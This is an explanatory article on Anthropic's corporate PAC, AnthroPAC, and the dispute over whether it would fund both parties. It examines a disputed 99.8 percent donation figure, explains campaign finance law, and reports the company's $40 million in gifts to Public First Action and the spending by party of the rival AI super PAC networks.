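# AnthroPAC's promise to fund both parties, and the doubts raised by Anthropic's political record

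## What AnthroPAC promised and who doubted it

AnthroPAC is the political action committee of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic. A political action committee, or PAC, collects money to spend on elections. AnthroPAC collects it from Anthropic's employees and gives it to candidates for the US Congress. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company is based in San Francisco and develops the Claude family of AI models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic states that purpose as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI".

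Anthropic registered AnthroPAC on Friday 3 April 2026, seven months before the midterm elections. News reports that day said the committee would support both Republicans and Democrats. Several allies of President Trump, a Republican, did not believe it, and the news site Breitbart supported their case by reporting that 99 percent of Anthropic's past donations had gone to the left. Both sides were predicting how the committee would spend its money, which is easy to check because American law requires a PAC to publish whom it pays. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) showed a running total of $198,250 in gifts to candidates as of 1 December.

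### The filing

The argument began with a routine filing, the statement of organization that every new committee sends to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that collects and publishes reports of federal campaign donations. Anthropic's treasurer, Allison Rossi, signed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. Most of the remaining details come from The Hill's *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026). The committee would be funded only by voluntary contributions from employees, with a limit of $5,000 per person a year. A board of directors, which The Hill described as bipartisan, would oversee it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have PACs with the same structure, but this was Anthropic's first.

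Reporters disagreed about what the $5,000 limit applies to. The Hill and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) correctly described it as the most that one person may pay into the PAC in a year, while the Washington Examiner wrote that employees could give up to $5,000 per candidate. Employees' contributions to AnthroPAC are pooled, and the people who run the committee, rather than individual donors, normally decide which candidates receive the money.

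A separate limit applies to the PAC's contributions to candidates. For an established committee, that limit is also $5,000, but it applies per election, and the primary and general elections count separately. To qualify, a committee must have been registered with the FEC for six months and meet other conditions, so AnthroPAC could not have qualified before October. Until it qualifies, a committee can give a candidate $3,500 per election, the same as an individual in the 2026 cycle.

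Readers looking up the filing could confuse AnthroPAC with AnthropPAC, a committee with an extra "p" that a private individual registered on 6 April. AnthropPAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026) lists "NONE" under "connected organization", where a company's PAC would name the company, and an attached note reads "Please don't make the machines that kill us all". The committee is a protest, and its finances have no bearing on Anthropic's giving.

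### Why the money has to come from staff

Federal law bars Anthropic, like any other company, from giving its own money to federal candidates, political parties or ordinary PACs. The Tillman Act of 1907 first banned corporate gifts to federal campaigns, and the ban survives in the Federal Election Campaign Act, now the main campaign finance statute.

The law does allow a company to set up a corporate PAC, legally called a "separate segregated fund" because its money must be kept apart from the company's. Staff contribute voluntarily, and the fund may give limited sums directly to candidates, parties and leadership PACs, the committees that politicians run to support other politicians. The company may cover the fund's running costs. It may ask managers and shareholders for donations at any time, and other staff up to twice a year, but it may not punish anyone who declines. The Hill reported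 that AnthroPAC's money would come from voluntary donations and not from the company. Both this and the public reports of what the PAC raises and spends are legal requirements more than choices by Anthropic.

Super PACs follow very different rules. They date from 2010, when federal courts struck down limits on political spending independent of any candidate in *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them on advertising for or against any candidate, but it may not give to a candidate or coordinate with one. It must name its donors to the FEC. The largest super PAC in the AI field is Leading the Future, which Axios (2026) describes as backed by technology executives and investors who want rapid AI development and lighter regulation.

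A 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after the paragraph of the tax code that exempts it from income tax, generally does not have to disclose its donors publicly. It may campaign on issues without limit and do some election work, provided that elections are not its main activity. It may also give money to a super PAC, whose report then lists the nonprofit as the donor, not the people who funded it. Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards, is a 501(c)(4), and Axios reported its ties to three super PACs that back candidates across the political spectrum.

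Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced the gift itself. The gift was legal because the ban on company donations covers candidates, parties and ordinary PACs, but not nonprofits. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and stated that the donations "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

It would take 4,000 employees, each giving AnthroPAC the yearly maximum, to match the February cheque. But apart from employees' personal donations, AnthroPAC is the only way for money linked to Anthropic to go directly to a candidate's campaign, so it is the natural place to look for a party preference, if there is one.

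### Who promised what

The public learned of the promise to fund both parties through reporters. The Hill wrote that it had "learned" how the committee would work and that AnthroPAC was "expected to be bipartisan". American newspapers usually use "has learned" for information from a source they have agreed not to name. The source may well have been an Anthropic spokesperson, but the article quotes nobody from the company.

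The information cannot have come from the FEC's standard form either, because the form has spaces for a treasurer, a keeper of records and a bank, but not for board members or the parties a corporate PAC intends to support.

Other outlets used slightly different wording. Bloomberg Government dropped "expected" and reported that the PAC "will donate to candidates from both parties". The Washington Examiner kept "expected" and added an overlooked condition, that the candidates would be those "who align with Anthropic's interests in helping shape federal AI policy".

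Anthropic seems never to have published a pledge about AnthroPAC. The expectation that it would fund both parties came from an unnamed source, and Anthropic is not known to have confirmed or contradicted it, so "promise" is too strong a word. There is no known target for how the money would be split between the parties, and no public list of board members from which an outsider could judge how bipartisan the board is.

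The company had used similar language two months earlier about a different organisation. When it announced the February gift, Anthropic wrote that Public First Action would work with "Republicans, Democrats, and Independents" who shared certain policy priorities, including transparency rules for AI developers and export controls on AI chips. It added, "These policies aren't partisan." But Public First Action is an outside group that decides for itself whom to support, and a statement about that group's plans does not bind AnthroPAC, which Anthropic set up for its own staff.

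Read literally, the expectation committed no one to very much. A PAC that gave nineteen cheques to Democrats and one to a Republican would still have given to candidates from both parties, and a board with a single Republican would still be bipartisan in some sense. Most people in Washington would take "bipartisan" to mean something closer to the habits of other large companies' PACs, which tend to spread their money widely.

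The *Washington Examiner*'s condition complicates things further, because a committee that picks candidates for their views on AI policy will end up with whatever party balance exists among the candidates who hold those views. If more Democrats than Republicans in a given year want the rules that Anthropic wants, more of the money will go to Democrats, even if nobody on the board cares about party.

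### The reaction on 3 and 4 April

The mockery began the same day. The Hill reported that "a handful of Trump-aligned figures", whom it did not name, doubted that the PAC would give to both parties because of Anthropic's bad relations with the administration and its past donations to Democrats.

The best known of the doubters was the technology investor David Sacks, who commented "Both parties lol". Much of the remark's weight came from his role as the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, but he had left that role by the time of the filing on 3 April. Reuters had reported on 26 March that he was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had run out. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026), written for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, explains that the law limits such employees to 130 days of service. Sacks no longer ran AI policy,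 but he kept a formal line to the president as co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

Three other people with large followings on the right joined in: Katie Miller, a podcast host and former Trump administration official who is married to Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff; Alex Bruesewitz, a political consultant who advises Trump; and Jordan Schachtel, an independent journalist who publishes a newsletter called The Dossier. Breitbart, a news site that strongly supports the president, then published an article about the doubts, centred on the 99 percent claim. The full claim is that 99.8 percent of Anthropic's past political donations went to Democrats or "leftists", a number that depends heavily on whose donations one counts.

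None of this was evidence about AnthroPAC. On the day of the filing the committee had no record of giving, so the doubters could not have known anything about its choices, and "Both parties lol" is not an argument in any case. They were reasoning from what they knew of the company. (The Hill's unnamed source was at least in a position to know what the founders of the PAC intended, though an intention is cheap to announce.)

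A reporter outside Trump's camp also joked that a maximum gift to Alex Bores would soon follow. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York state legislature, was running for Congress in central Manhattan, and his race had already become a proxy war between AI companies. In February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), the Democratic arm of Public First Action put $450,000 behind him, after a super PAC with money from AI billionaires had spent $1.1 million on ads and messages attacking him.

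The joke is consistent with either theory of what Anthropic wants. Bores is a Democrat, which fits Sacks's theory. He also favours AI safety regulation, which was the reason for the fight over his seat, and a Republican with the same views might have prompted the same joke. Even the largest donation a PAC may make for one election would have been about a hundredth of the cost of the February campaign on his behalf.

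### The argument behind the mockery

Written out in full, the doubters' reasoning has a respectable shape:

1. Nearly all the political money that has come from Anthropic in the past went to Democrats.
2. Anthropic is now in an open fight with a Republican administration.
3. People who gave that way before, and who have since acquired a grievance, will run a PAC in the same spirit.
4. So AnthroPAC will favour Democrats, whatever the launch reports said.

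The doubters stated the first two steps and left the third to the reader.

Before April 2026, donations to candidates for Congress or the presidency could "come from Anthropic", as the first step puts it, only in the sense that people who worked there made them personally. The company had no PAC until then, and the law forbade it to give to federal candidates itself. Its name appears next to such donations in the FEC's records because campaigns have to report their larger donors' employers. These donations may reveal a good deal about the politics of the staff, but the company did not decide to make them.

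The facts favour the doubters on the second step. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measure. The Washington Examiner reported that the Justice Department gave notice on 2 April, the day before Anthropic registered its PAC, that it would appeal. It is much less clear how such a dispute would affect donations. A company in that position has a motive to help the other party, but also a motive to seek allies in the president's party, which held both houses of Congress in April 2026. A PAC is useful for seeking allies because it may give directly to sitting lawmakers.

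The argument depends mostly on its third step. Employees choose who receives their personal donations, but a board with its own purposes decides how to spend what they give to AnthroPAC. A staff of committed Democrats could in principle fund a committee that gives half its donations to Republicans, provided that enough of them thought the company's aims in Washington justified it. It is fair to ask whether they would accept that, but the donation records from before April could not settle the question.

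The doubters did not separate two versions of their conclusion. The stronger version, which Sacks's "lol" suggests, is that Republicans would get nothing or a token cheque or two. The milder version is that Democrats would get more than Republicans. If AnthroPAC's money split 70 to 30 in the Democrats' favour, only the milder version would be right, and the PAC would still have done everything that The Hill's source led people to expect.

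## How the 99 percent figure was calculated

The doubters' argument starts from the claim that nearly all of Anthropic's past political money went to Democrats. That claim depends on one calculation, which Breitbart published on 15 March 2026, almost three weeks before Anthropic registered its PAC. By Breitbart's count, people connected with the company had given more than $200 million, about $335,000 of it to Republicans. That makes the Republican share 0.17 percent, and the remainder is the 99.8 percent figure that circulated in April.

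The subtraction is correct, but the problem is the $200 million. More than half of it came from a man who has never worked for Anthropic, and some of it dates from before Anthropic existed. The Democratic share among employees alone was 82 percent, which is still lopsided but roughly what one would expect of a technology company in San Francisco.

### From "backers" to "the company"

A smaller total had already appeared in 2025. In early August, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the US government, approved Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as AI vendors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats before firm's federal AI vendor list* then reported that Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors had given more than $174 million to Democrats "in recent election cycles". The article included no total for Republicans,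 so it couldn't be used to calculate a percentage.

No one could have reconstructed the $174 million total either. The Examiner gave amounts for four donors: $38 million from the investor Dustin Moskovitz, more than $20 million from the board member Reed Hastings, $5.6 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and $214,000 from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Those amounts add up to about $64 million, leaving about $110 million unexplained. The article also names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who invested early in Anthropic, but gives no amount for him. Gulf News' *Billionaires who funded 2020 US election campaign* put his gifts for that campaign at $6 million, which would account for only a small part of the gap. Bankman-Fried's inclusion among Anthropic's backers in 2025 is also odd, since the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy had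 sold its Anthropic shares the year before.

As people repeated the total, they became less careful about whose money it was. Further down in its article, the Examiner paraphrased a former Trump official and attributed the money to "Anthropic and its backers". The website Aigazine wrote that "the firm sent more than $174 million to Democratic causes". Breitbart's March article raised the total to over $200 million and described the donors as founders, board members and employees. This leaves out investors, although the largest donor on its list is one. By April the money was being described as the company's past donations.

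Taken literally, that last version is wrong, because the only large political gift Anthropic is known to have made by then was the $20 million to the bipartisan Public First Action.

Someone other than Breitbart may have calculated the 99.8 percent figure. *Anthropic's historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* (Moynihan, 2026), a New York Post column from November, credits it to the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, and describes the donors as Anthropic's "board, founders and employees". Breitbart's March article gives the same percentage and the same three groups, so both probably draw on one analysis. The Bull Moose Project is not known to have published its list of donors, the years it covered or its rules for deciding who belonged to Anthropic, so anyone checking the claim has only the few amounts that Breitbart printed.

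### Who is in the count

Breitbart lists $110 million from Moskovitz, $20 million from Hastings, $998,000 from employees and $103,600 from Amodei, which add up to about $131 million. The remaining $70 million or so, more than a third of the advertised total, is not attributed to any donor. This is a guess, but Schmidt and Bankman-Fried may account for a good part of it, since the Examiner had counted both and Bankman-Fried was one of the biggest donors of the 2022 campaign.

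Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later ran the software company Asana. He invested early in Anthropic, but he did not found it, and he is not known to have worked there or sat on its board. He therefore belongs to none of the three groups Breitbart named, yet he supplied 84 percent of the money on its list.

Tallies that group donations by the donor's reported employer list Moskovitz's money under Asana. Wikipedia's article *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the contributions listed under Asana for the 2020 election at around $45 million, almost all of it from him and his wife, Cari Tuna. That made Asana the second-largest contributor to Joe Biden's campaign, after Bloomberg LP. Breitbart's count thus attributes to Anthropic money that other tallies had already attributed to Asana.

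Counting early funders' donations as a company's own produces strange results elsewhere too. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and paid for much of its early work, and by late October 2024 he had given $132 million to Trump and Republican races, according to Fortune (2024). *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) reports from FEC records that Reid Hoffman, a founding investor in OpenAI, had given more than $55 million to Democrats in four years. If both men's donations were counted as OpenAI's, the company would come out about 70 percent Republican in the autumn of 2024, when Musk was suing it.

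Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is a better fit, because he does sit on Anthropic's board. But he joined in May 2025, after making the gifts that the Examiner described, which included $7 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election. Gulf News reported that he and his wife, Patty Quillin, gave $5 million in 2020, mostly to a super PAC for Democratic Senate candidates. He made these gifts as a rich Democrat whose money came from films and television. The doubters could fairly reply that a company that picks one of the Democratic Party's largest donors as a director is not very worried about how that looks to Republicans, but the $20 million he gave before joining the board was not Anthropic's money.

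Anthropic was founded in 2021, which rules out many more donations, since nobody gave in the 2020 campaign as its founder, director, employee or investor. Moskovitz alone gave at least $23 million to Future Forward, the main super PAC behind Biden, between July and mid-October 2020, according to Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*. Amodei made his gifts from that year and earlier while working for previous employers.

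### Checking the amounts

The largest mistake in Breitbart's list is the $103 million it credited Moskovitz with giving in support of Harris. The Examiner reported $38 million, and *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but 'Election Safeguards' Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash* (Lucas, 2026) cited the Financial Times for the same amount. Both the Examiner and Lucas's outlet, The Daily Signal, are conservative, so neither had a reason to make the gift look small. Reports published during the campaign fit the lower amount: Fortune (2024) recorded $3 million from him to Future Forward in September 2024 and $25 million more in October. The Wikipedia article lists $10 million and "a further" $38 million. Even if those gifts are separate, the total is $48 million, less than half of what Breitbart reported.

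The $103 million may be a total for three elections that was attributed to the last one alone. Fortune (2016) reported that Moskovitz pledged $20 million in September 2016 to groups supporting Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. Adding about $45 million for Biden in 2020 and $38 million for Harris in 2024 gives $103 million. The match could be a coincidence, but a three-election total would also explain why Breitbart named Clinton among the recipients of money given "since 2020", although she last ran for office in 2016.

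His $110 million total looks more believable if it covers his whole career as a donor. Brice and Rapp counted more than $55 million to Democrats in the four years to September 2024, and the $25 million from October brings that to more than $80 million. The money for Clinton and her allies in 2016 eventually reached $35 million, according to The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton*. Together these come to at least $115 million, so Breitbart's figure is roughly right for 2016 onwards but too high for 2020 onwards.

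Totals like these are easy to get wrong, because a committee that corrects an FEC report files the whole report again, and a careless search of the raw data picks up both versions. InfluenceWatch's *Future Forward PAC (FF PAC)*, a profile on a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, says Moskovitz gave the super PAC $91.78 million in 2020. It very probably counts most of the money twice. Half of its figure is $45.89 million, which is $1 million less than the $46.89 million that the donor database LittleSis shows for his gifts to the same committee. The contributions the profile lists from named individuals, together with $29 million from Future Forward's parent organisation, also add up to about $150 million, more than the $141.6 million it says the super PAC spent in the whole 2020 campaign.

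Something similar may explain the two totals for Amodei. The Examiner's $214,000 is a little over twice Breitbart's $103,600. Wealthy donors often write one large cheque to a joint fundraising committee, which divides the money between a candidate and several party committees. FEC records can show both the original cheque and the shares, and adding them all together counts the money twice. The Examiner may also have gone further back, since its list of recipients includes Clinton. Choosing between the totals would require a list of the individual gifts, but the choice hardly affects the percentage. Both totals are much smaller than the $1 million that Amodei gave in 2026 to a super PAC favouring AI safeguards. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported that gift in July, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, after all these counts had been made.

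Katie Miller, one of those who voiced doubts on 3 April, put the Democratic share at 100 percent for 2024. A single recorded gift to a Republican that year would disprove this, but Breitbart's numbers are not broken down by year, so the $335,000 for Republicans could all have come before or after 2024. Her figure, like the one for the longer period, means little unless it is clear whether "Anthropic" refers to the staff or to Moskovitz.

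Even a careful count from FEC data would have gaps. Campaigns have to itemise a person's gifts only once they total more than $200, so small donors are mostly missing. The employer column is also unreliable. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Brice and Rapp noted that individual records omit money given through companies and nonprofits, which can be substantial. Shultz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that the FEC does not cover races for state office. These gaps could move the employees' percentage by a few points in either direction, but they could not hide large Republican support among the megadonors.

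### The shares recalculated

The table below adds the donors one at a time, using Breitbart's amounts and assuming that Amodei, Hastings and Moskovitz gave only to Democrats.

| Whose donations | Total | To Democrats | Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | $998,000 | $818,000 | 82% |
| Employees and Amodei | $1.10 million | $0.92 million | 84% |
| Employees, Amodei and Hastings | $21.1 million | $20.9 million | 99.1% |
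| Employees, Amodei, Hastings and Moskovitz | $131.1 million | $130.9 million | 99.9% |
| Breitbart's full total | over $200 million | all but $335,000 | 99.8% |

If Breitbart already included Amodei among the employees, the second row is the same as the first. With the Examiner's higher amount for him, the second row becomes 85 percent.

Hastings accounts for nearly all of the difference between 82 and 99 percent. His $20 million is about twenty times what all the employees gave together, so once he is included, their choices barely affect the percentage, and adding other donors changes it little. This is also why Breitbart's errors about Moskovitz barely affect its percentage. Replacing his $110 million with the 2024 figure of $38 million lowers the fourth row only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent. The the percentage is stable because Hastings's donation is so large, which also makes it a poor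 measure of how the employees gave.

In 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC, according to Shultz. Adding one more gift of that size to Breitbart's full total would lower the Democratic share from 99.8 to 99.7 percent, but adding it to the employees' total would lower theirs from 82 to 66 percent. A figure that one cheque can change this much is a weak guide to what a whole staff believes, so the doubters' opponents should not rely too heavily on the 82 percent either.

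The 99 percent figure comes from a small number of donors. By the end of March 2026, Transformer's analysis had found more than $880,000 in donations from Anthropic employees, an average of over $12,500 per donor, which implies around 70 donors. Breitbart's figure of $998,000 may cover mostly the same donations. If so, employees gave little in earlier campaigns, and most of their "past donations" were a few months old when the argument began.

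The other 18 percent of the employees' money, about $180,000, may not all have gone to Republicans, because some committees have no party. Even if it did, at least $155,000 of the $335,000 that Breitbart counted for Republicans must have come from other people. Breitbart did not say who they were, but one or more of the richer donors probably gave some of it.

Still, the doubters were right that the donations lean heavily towards Democrats. Every version of the count shows this, including the one most favourable to Anthropic. The founders do not seem to be an exception, since Amodei's recorded gifts went to Democrats and, as Shultz found, none of the few donations Brown made before 2026 went to Republicans. But "leftists" is an exaggeration, because the recipients that the Examiner and the other outlets name are at the centre of the Democratic Party: Biden, Clinton, Harris, the Democratic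 National Committee and the large super PACs allied with them.

Whether 82 percent is unusual depends on the comparison. In the 2020 campaign, employees of internet companies gave 98 percent of their money to Democrats, according to CNBC figures reported by Gulf News. In *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, Pardes and Burke found that 15 percent went to Republicans at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta during a later midterm campaign, probably 2022. Campaigns and methods differ, so the three-point gap between those companies and Anthropic is not meaningful. On this evidence, Anthropic's staff gave much as people at other large technology companies do. Three of those companies, Google, Amazon and Meta, have PACs that give to both parties.

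### What it could predict about AnthroPAC

Breitbart's count includes only money given before AnthroPAC existed. That alone does not make it useless, because forecasts based on past behaviour are often right. But they go wrong when they use one group's behaviour to predict another's.

Moskovitz is not an employee, so he is outside AnthroPAC's pool of donors. Breitbart credits him with giving $110 million, while AnthroPAC's donors, whether engineers or founders, can each give at most $5,000 a year. That limit prevents one or two enormous donors from dominating the fund's total, as they did in the 99.8 percent figure.

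Most of the megadonors' money also went into presidential elections, where a donor has to take a side. A PAC for congressional candidates chooses among hundreds of races and can support Democrats in some and Republicans in others. Somebody who gave $38 million to stop Trump in 2024 might not object to a $5,000 cheque for a Republican senator who wanted to regulate AI.

The employees' own donations are the most relevant part of the count, but the few dozen people who wrote large personal cheques may not be the ones who join a company PAC. Staff who dislike the idea of funding Republicans can stay out of a PAC that is expected to do so.

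If AnthroPAC had split its donations the way Anthropic's employees did, Republicans would have received up to $18,000 of every $100,000. Under Breitbart's percentage, they would have received about $170.

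## Anthropic's stated political aims and its $40 million for Public First Action

Breitbart counted money given by other people, such as Dustin Moskovitz's donations to help Kamala Harris. In 2026, Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action in two gifts and spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of the year. Both sums are far larger than AnthroPAC's $198,250. Anthropic's leaders chose where this money went, so it is better evidence of what the company wants than Moskovitz's donations are.

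### The policies it asks for

When Anthropic announced the first gift on 12 February, it named four policies that it and Public First Action both supported. One would require companies building the most powerful models to show the public how they manage the risks, while exempting smaller developers. Another was a federal law on AI. Until Congress passed one with stronger safeguards, Anthropic would oppose "preemption", meaning Congress overriding state AI laws. The other two were export controls on AI chips, to keep the US ahead of authoritarian rivals, and narrow rules against AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks.

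By 21 July, when Anthropic announced the second gift, it had come to consider transparency alone "insufficient". It said developers should have to test models that could cause a catastrophe and submit them to outside evaluation, and governments should be able to fine companies and slow or block the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the output of a competitor's model without permission.

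Anthropic says its policies are neither partisan nor self-interested. The second claim is only half convincing. Compulsory testing would cost the company money and expose it to fines, but chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would protect its main product. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker, mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that suit its business. They may be right, but that would not make the company partisan, because a business that wants a law passed needs votes and has little reason to care which party they come from.

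### Lobbying and the plan for 2028

Anthropic reported spending $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter it spent $1.97 million, compared with $1.25 million for the chipmaker Nvidia, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $5.99 million for Meta, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the total for the two quarters, $3.57 million, was more than Anthropic spent in all of 2025.

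*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. Stan's second-quarter figures for the three companies total only $4.4 million, so POGO probably counted something that Stan left out, such as fees to outside firms.

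In the first quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists discussed military procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", all of which relate to its quarrel with the Pentagon. In the second, they concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. They met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House. Disclosure forms name the chamber or agency that lobbyists contacted but not the individual lawmaker, so they don't show how the contacts were split between the parties. But Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers in 2026, so Anthropic probably devoted a large part of its substantial lobbying spending that year to persuading them.

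In October Anthropic advertised for someone to build a "presidential engagement program" for the 2028 election. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* that this person would offer candidates "in both parties" and their advisers education on AI policy "on equal terms", and would also run the company's political funding programme. This commitment to even-handedness is more exact than anything reported about AnthroPAC in April, but Anthropic made it in a job advertisement and has yet to act on it.

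Forlini's outside experts were wary of Anthropic's motives for the plan rather than of any bias towards one party. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which studies corporate political spending, had not seen a company set up such a formal programme and took it as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, thought Anthropic was starting to build relationships with whoever would be in the White House in 2029.

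### A network with an arm for each party

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, co-founded Public First Action. Carson also leads Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC that supports Democrats, and Stewart leads its Republican counterpart, Defending Our Values. A third super PAC, Public First, collects money, much of it from Anthropic's staff, and passes it to the other two rather than buying election advertising itself.

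This arrangement is common among industries that want allies in both parties. The rival network, Leading the Future, has a Democratic arm called Think Big and a Republican one called American Mission. With separate arms, a network can tell Republican voters that a candidate is a true conservative and give Democratic voters a very different message, without the same committee's name appearing on both ads.

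Public First Action supplies most of the network's election money. By 30 September, the nonprofit had given Jobs and Democracy $15.4 million, according to FEC data in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It had also given $7.9 million to the Republican arm, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), and $1 million to the Public First super PAC, for a total of about $24.3 million.

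For two months nearly everyone assumed, understandably, that this was Anthropic's money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) made the assumption in its headline. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported, citing a company statement, that Anthropic would spend the money on backing candidates. The statement had not said so. It described a gift for public education and the promotion of safeguards, but in it Anthropic also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side, and readers concluded that the gift would be spent on candidates.

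### The restriction and the contractor ban

In April Anthropic corrected the impression when a spokesperson said that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", according to *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* in Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

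That ban is stricter than the general ban on company donations, which still lets an ordinary company give any amount to a super PAC. A company that holds a federal contract, or is negotiating for one, may not contribute to any party, committee or candidate, or to any person "for any political purpose or use", and the FEC has fined contractors for giving to super PACs. Anthropic was selling Claude to the Pentagon when it made the February gift, so giving the $20 million to pay for election advertising could have broken the law, even with a nonprofit in between. A gift limited to public education avoids the problem.

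The law exempts corporate PACs from the ban because their money comes from employees, who may also give personally. AnthroPAC is therefore lawful whether or not Anthropic is a contractor. Perplexity, also a contractor, took a different approach and gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

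The April statement of the restriction mentioned only federal elections, but in July Anthropic wrote that neither gift could influence the election of a candidate for "federal, state, or local office". The April wording would have allowed Public First Action to spend Anthropic's money on helping Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator it supported for governor of Tennessee, but the July wording ruled this out. Anthropic is not known to have published the terms of either gift, so the public has only the company's word for what they are and when it set them.

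Transformer mainly criticized Anthropic and Public First Action for not correcting the many articles that got it wrong, a mistake that was useful to both. It made the network look like a match for Leading the Future, and it may have attracted other donors and encouraged politicians to support regulation in the belief that a rich ally would defend them. If Anthropic's money could not pay for election work, Transformer argued, the network might be even weaker against its rival than people had believed, and more of a "paper tiger" than a real counterweight.

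The complaint about the silence was fair, but the network was able to raise substantial money from other donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since the first $20 million. On those figures, Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the total. Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

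If the group kept to the restriction, all of the $24.3 million it had passed to super PACs by the end of September came from donors other than Anthropic, almost none of whom are publicly known. Transformer objected to the lack of disclosure in April, when the sum was $5.5 million, and found it ironic in a group that campaigns for transparency. The description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, which Citation Needed's page still uses, would then be wrong about the money spent on candidates.

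Anthropic's gifts may still have helped the election work indirectly. Election work cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must make up less than half of the group's spending. Every dollar Anthropic pays for education therefore increases the amount the group can spend on elections. If Public First Action spent the whole $40 million on education, it could spend nearly $40 million of other people's money on elections. Other donors would also have less need to pay for the group's polling and policy work.

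The line between education and electioneering is also not very clear. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. The advertisements may count as education because they did not tell anyone how to vote, though Gottheimer, a Democrat, probably welcomed them. It is not known who paid for them. The FEC's totals can leave out advertising of this kind, so they may not show everything the group did for politicians of either party.

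### Spending by party

Super PACs must report what they spend for or against each candidate. When Anthropic registered AnthroPAC in early April, the Public First network had spent $2.26 million in Democratic primaries and $964,000 in Republican ones. Leading the Future had spent $4.93 million and $3.16 million, respectively. Both networks had spent more in Democratic primaries, but some of Leading the Future's money there paid for attacks on a Democrat, Alex Bores.

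The table gives the totals after the election, from Transformer's data as of 1 December.

| Network and date | Democratic side | Republican side | Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, early April | $4.93 million | $3.16 million | 61% |
| Public First, early April | $2.26 million | $0.96 million | 70% |
| Public First, 1 December | $18.49 million | $7.88 million | 70% |
| Public First, 1 December, without the Bores race | $3.46 million | $7.88 million | 31% |

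The Public First network began and ended with 70 percent of its spending on the Democratic side, but that share fell in between. Most of the early Democratic money was probably for Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman with a March primary, on whom Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million. Spending on Republicans then narrowed the gap. An earlier snapshot by Citation Needed shows that of the first $10.9 million the network spent, 54 percent went to supporting Democrats and 42 percent to supporting Republicans. Heavy spending on the Bores race then pushed the Democratic share back up.

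Leading the Future, by contrast, favored Republicans among the candidates it supported. By about July it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, and another $8 million opposing Democrats. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that by October it had backed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

### The Bores race

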